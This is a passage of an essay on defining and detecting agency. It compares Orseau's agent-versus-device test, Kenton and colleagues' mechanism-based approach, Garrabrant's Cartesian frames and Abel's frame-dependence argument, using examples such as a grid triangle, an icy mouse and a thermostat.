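They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows about 10^14 deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, the odds still strongly favored an agent. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, it was almost certainly a device. Random movement fitted neither description well, but it fitted a device somewhat better, so the probability of a device was 0.92.

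In one case, the triangle set off for the magenta balloon, then changed direction and went to the green one. It was almost certainly an agent if agents may occasionally change their goals, but otherwise the device hypotheses fit better. The conclusion therefore depends on what kinds of agent there might be, which the observer has to decide before she starts.

She also needs to know where the system is. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with a sequence of inputs and outputs, so she can use their method to judge whether the triangle is better described as an agent, but not to work out that the triangle is the thing to test. With the evolved radio, she would have to find the aerial before she could apply the method.

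### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this kind of comparison, which it treats as a test of whether a goal gives a shorter description of the behavior. First, if a system makes only one choice between two actions, the description of its behavior is already too short for a goal to shorten. Second, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and if we consider only what the rock does, we might conclude that it is trying to stop the water.

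They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is

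Go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Go left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

so it goes right. If the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change goes left. To find out what the mouse wants, they can break the connection between where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. It then stops responding to changes in the ice, so it must have cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

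This test requires more than a record of behavior, because the experimenters have to change the world and see whether the policy changes. It still can't detect an agent that never finds out about the change. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that each agent responds optimally to every change. These assumptions rule out the anti-rational planner. Another assumption excludes separate agents with the same goal. If a robot and a human both want what the human wants, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

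The test also gives some surprising answers. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about a program that has finished learning. That would probably exclude the Go-playing network, which Orseau and colleagues use as a clear case for the intentional stance. Similarly, the finished circuit of the evolved radio wouldn't rearrange itself if high scores went to a different kind of output, but the computer that bred it would have produced a different circuit. So the best candidate for an agent in that laboratory includes the computer and its breeding program, and the circuit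 is their product.

A modeler has to choose the variables before the procedure can start. If she leaves out the mouse's choice and records only its position, the procedure labels the position as the decision. If she records the choice and the position but leaves out the cheese, it labels the position as the goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables are included. They advise that it should be clear how to measure and change each variable, but their method doesn't find the variables, and in Layzell's laboratory nobody would have thought to list the soldering iron.

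### One house described in two ways

Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed, make the choice of boundary explicit. A frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives one possible world in W for each pair:

A × E → W

It is a decision table with possible worlds in its cells. Suppose that a house has a heater, which a thermostat controls, and a window, which a resident opens and closes. There are four possible worlds, and the room is warm only if the heater is on and the window is closed. If the thermostat is the agent, the frame is

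| | Window open | Window closed |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | Cold | Warm |
| Heater off | Cold | Cold |

The thermostat can guarantee a cold room by switching the heater off, but neither of its options guarantees a warm one. If we instead draw the boundary around the thermostat and the resident together, the agent has four options and the environment has nothing left to vary:

| | The only state of the environment |
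|---|---|
| Heater on, window open | Cold |
| Heater on, window closed | Warm |
| Heater off, window open | Cold |
| Heater off, window closed | Cold |

This agent can guarantee a warm room, so the statement "the agent can keep the room warm" is now true. It was false before, even though the heater, the window and the four possible worlds have not changed.

Nothing in the mathematics makes the household a real agent. The resident may open the window whenever the heater comes on, in which case the heater is never on while the window is closed. The larger frame still includes that combination as an option because we put it there. We could also swap the rows and columns of the smaller frame, making whatever controls the window the agent and the thermostat part of its environment. The frame would look the same if the wind controlled the window. Cartesian frames describe what follows from each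 way of dividing up a world, but we can't use them to test whether either side chooses anything.

The division also affects what the options are. In the smaller table, every heater setting must be compatible with every window position. But a working thermostat switches the heater on when the room gets cold, so the heater setting may depend on the window. To represent that, we have to list policies as the options, such as "on only if the window is open". There are four such policies, and only two ignore the window.

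### Whether agency depends on the observer's choices

All these proposals leave something for an observer to choose. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable, and that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a "reference frame". They start from a common definition on which an agent has four properties, and argue that each one requires an arbitrary choice:

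- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In a learning program, we could put an entire neural network inside the boundary or only its last few layers, and even the optimal policy can depend on which we choose.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't, and a bird flapping its wings is. But on the account that Kenton and colleagues give, the verdict depends on the choice of variables.
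- An agent has a goal. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees wants exactly that, or that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock. If every outcome has the same reward, any behavior at all is optimal. So we need some principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
- An agent adapts to what it experiences. The robot vacuum cleaner with the lookup table does different things on clean and dirty squares, so we can call it adaptive. We can also say it isn't, because the table never changes.

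Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a reference frame mathematically, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

The argument that boundaries depend on a choice is convincing, and the house is an example, but it is less clear that the choice is arbitrary. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and at zero relative to her seat. Her speed depends on a frame of reference, but nobody is free to make it 50, and anyone who knows the speed of the train can convert one figure into the other. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar view of agency, defining it relative to several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. It denies that this makes agency an arbitrary effect of the observer, because the choices specify the level of description, and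 the paper's claims compare systems under the same choices.

Agency would be like speed if we had rules for converting a judgment about agency in one frame into a judgment in another. Garrabrant and colleagues define maps between Cartesian frames, which partly do this for options. Nobody seems to have done it for goals, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a definition of a reference frame.

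The argument about adaptation looks weaker. Two people who disagree about whether the vacuum cleaner is adaptive can still agree on every output it will ever give. They mean different things by "adaptive", and the disagreement ends once they explain their meanings. Many ordinary words are vague in this way, and people don't conclude that the facts depend on an observer.

Whether attributing goals to a system is arbitrary depends on whether one principle for choosing between descriptions is better than the others. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power, following Dennett, but leave the question open. If that principle is right, we can't say that a rock wants to be taken for a rock, because that description doesn't help us predict anything new. Their argument therefore shows that we need a principle, but not that any principle will do.

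Dennett thought that the intentional stance identifies something real. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he places an order, without thinking of him as having beliefs. In his view, they would miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That fact doesn't depend on who is watching. But we still have to choose to ask about orders rather than finger movements, so his example supports the view that agency depends on the level of description but isn't arbitrary.

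*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) treats this kind of dependence as a defect. It observes that approaches that model agents from the outside, including the one by Kenton and colleagues, may give different results depending on the level of agency the observer assumes. That is a reason to want a definition that doesn't depend on an observer, but it doesn't show that one exists.

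Observers can also make mistakes within a frame. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program with two parts, a "critic" that estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" that follows the critic's advice. They consider two models of the program accurate: a detailed one with two agents, and a coarser one that combines some of the variables and has one agent. But in another model, which also looks reasonable, only the critic is an agent. By the usual analysis, this model falsely implies that the program isn't trying to influence its reward.

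### What a boundary settles

Once we have chosen a boundary and listed what crosses it, many statements about a black box become ordinary factual claims. What the system outputs for a given input is one of them, though Moore's result limits how sure we can be about inputs we haven't tried. Other statements need further choices:

| Statement | What we need besides a boundary and a list of inputs and outputs |
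|---|---|
| It gives this output for that input | Nothing |
| It has the same policy as another system | A way to match the inputs and outputs of the two |
| It would act differently if its actions had different effects | The variables outside it, and a decision on whether it includes its designers |
| It can guarantee a certain result | A list of its options and of what the environment might do |
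| It wants a certain result | An assumption about how well it pursues what it wants |

We can also test the boundary. When somebody unplugged the soldering iron, the oscillators stopped, although no input on the intended diagram had changed. Memory or random noise inside the system can also change an output while the inputs stay the same. But if the output reliably stops whenever somebody pulls out the same plug, the list of inputs is incomplete, whatever the observer's purposes. So many boundaries may be acceptable, but some are wrong for a given description.

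Whether process irrelevance holds also depends on where the boundary is drawn, as with the heat from the chocolate sorter. In Layzell's laboratory, nobody could have listed the relevant side effects in advance, because the breeding program exploited effects that engineers normally try to suppress.

Options are the hardest to recover from a physical description. A complete record of the house would include every time the thermostat switched the heater on, and the laws of physics would explain each one. To say that the thermostat could have left the heater off, we have to imagine a change somewhere, perhaps in the position of a switch, the temperature at the sensor or the thermostat's wiring. Each change gives a different account of what the thermostat could have done and what would have happened next, and the record doesn't determine which change to use.
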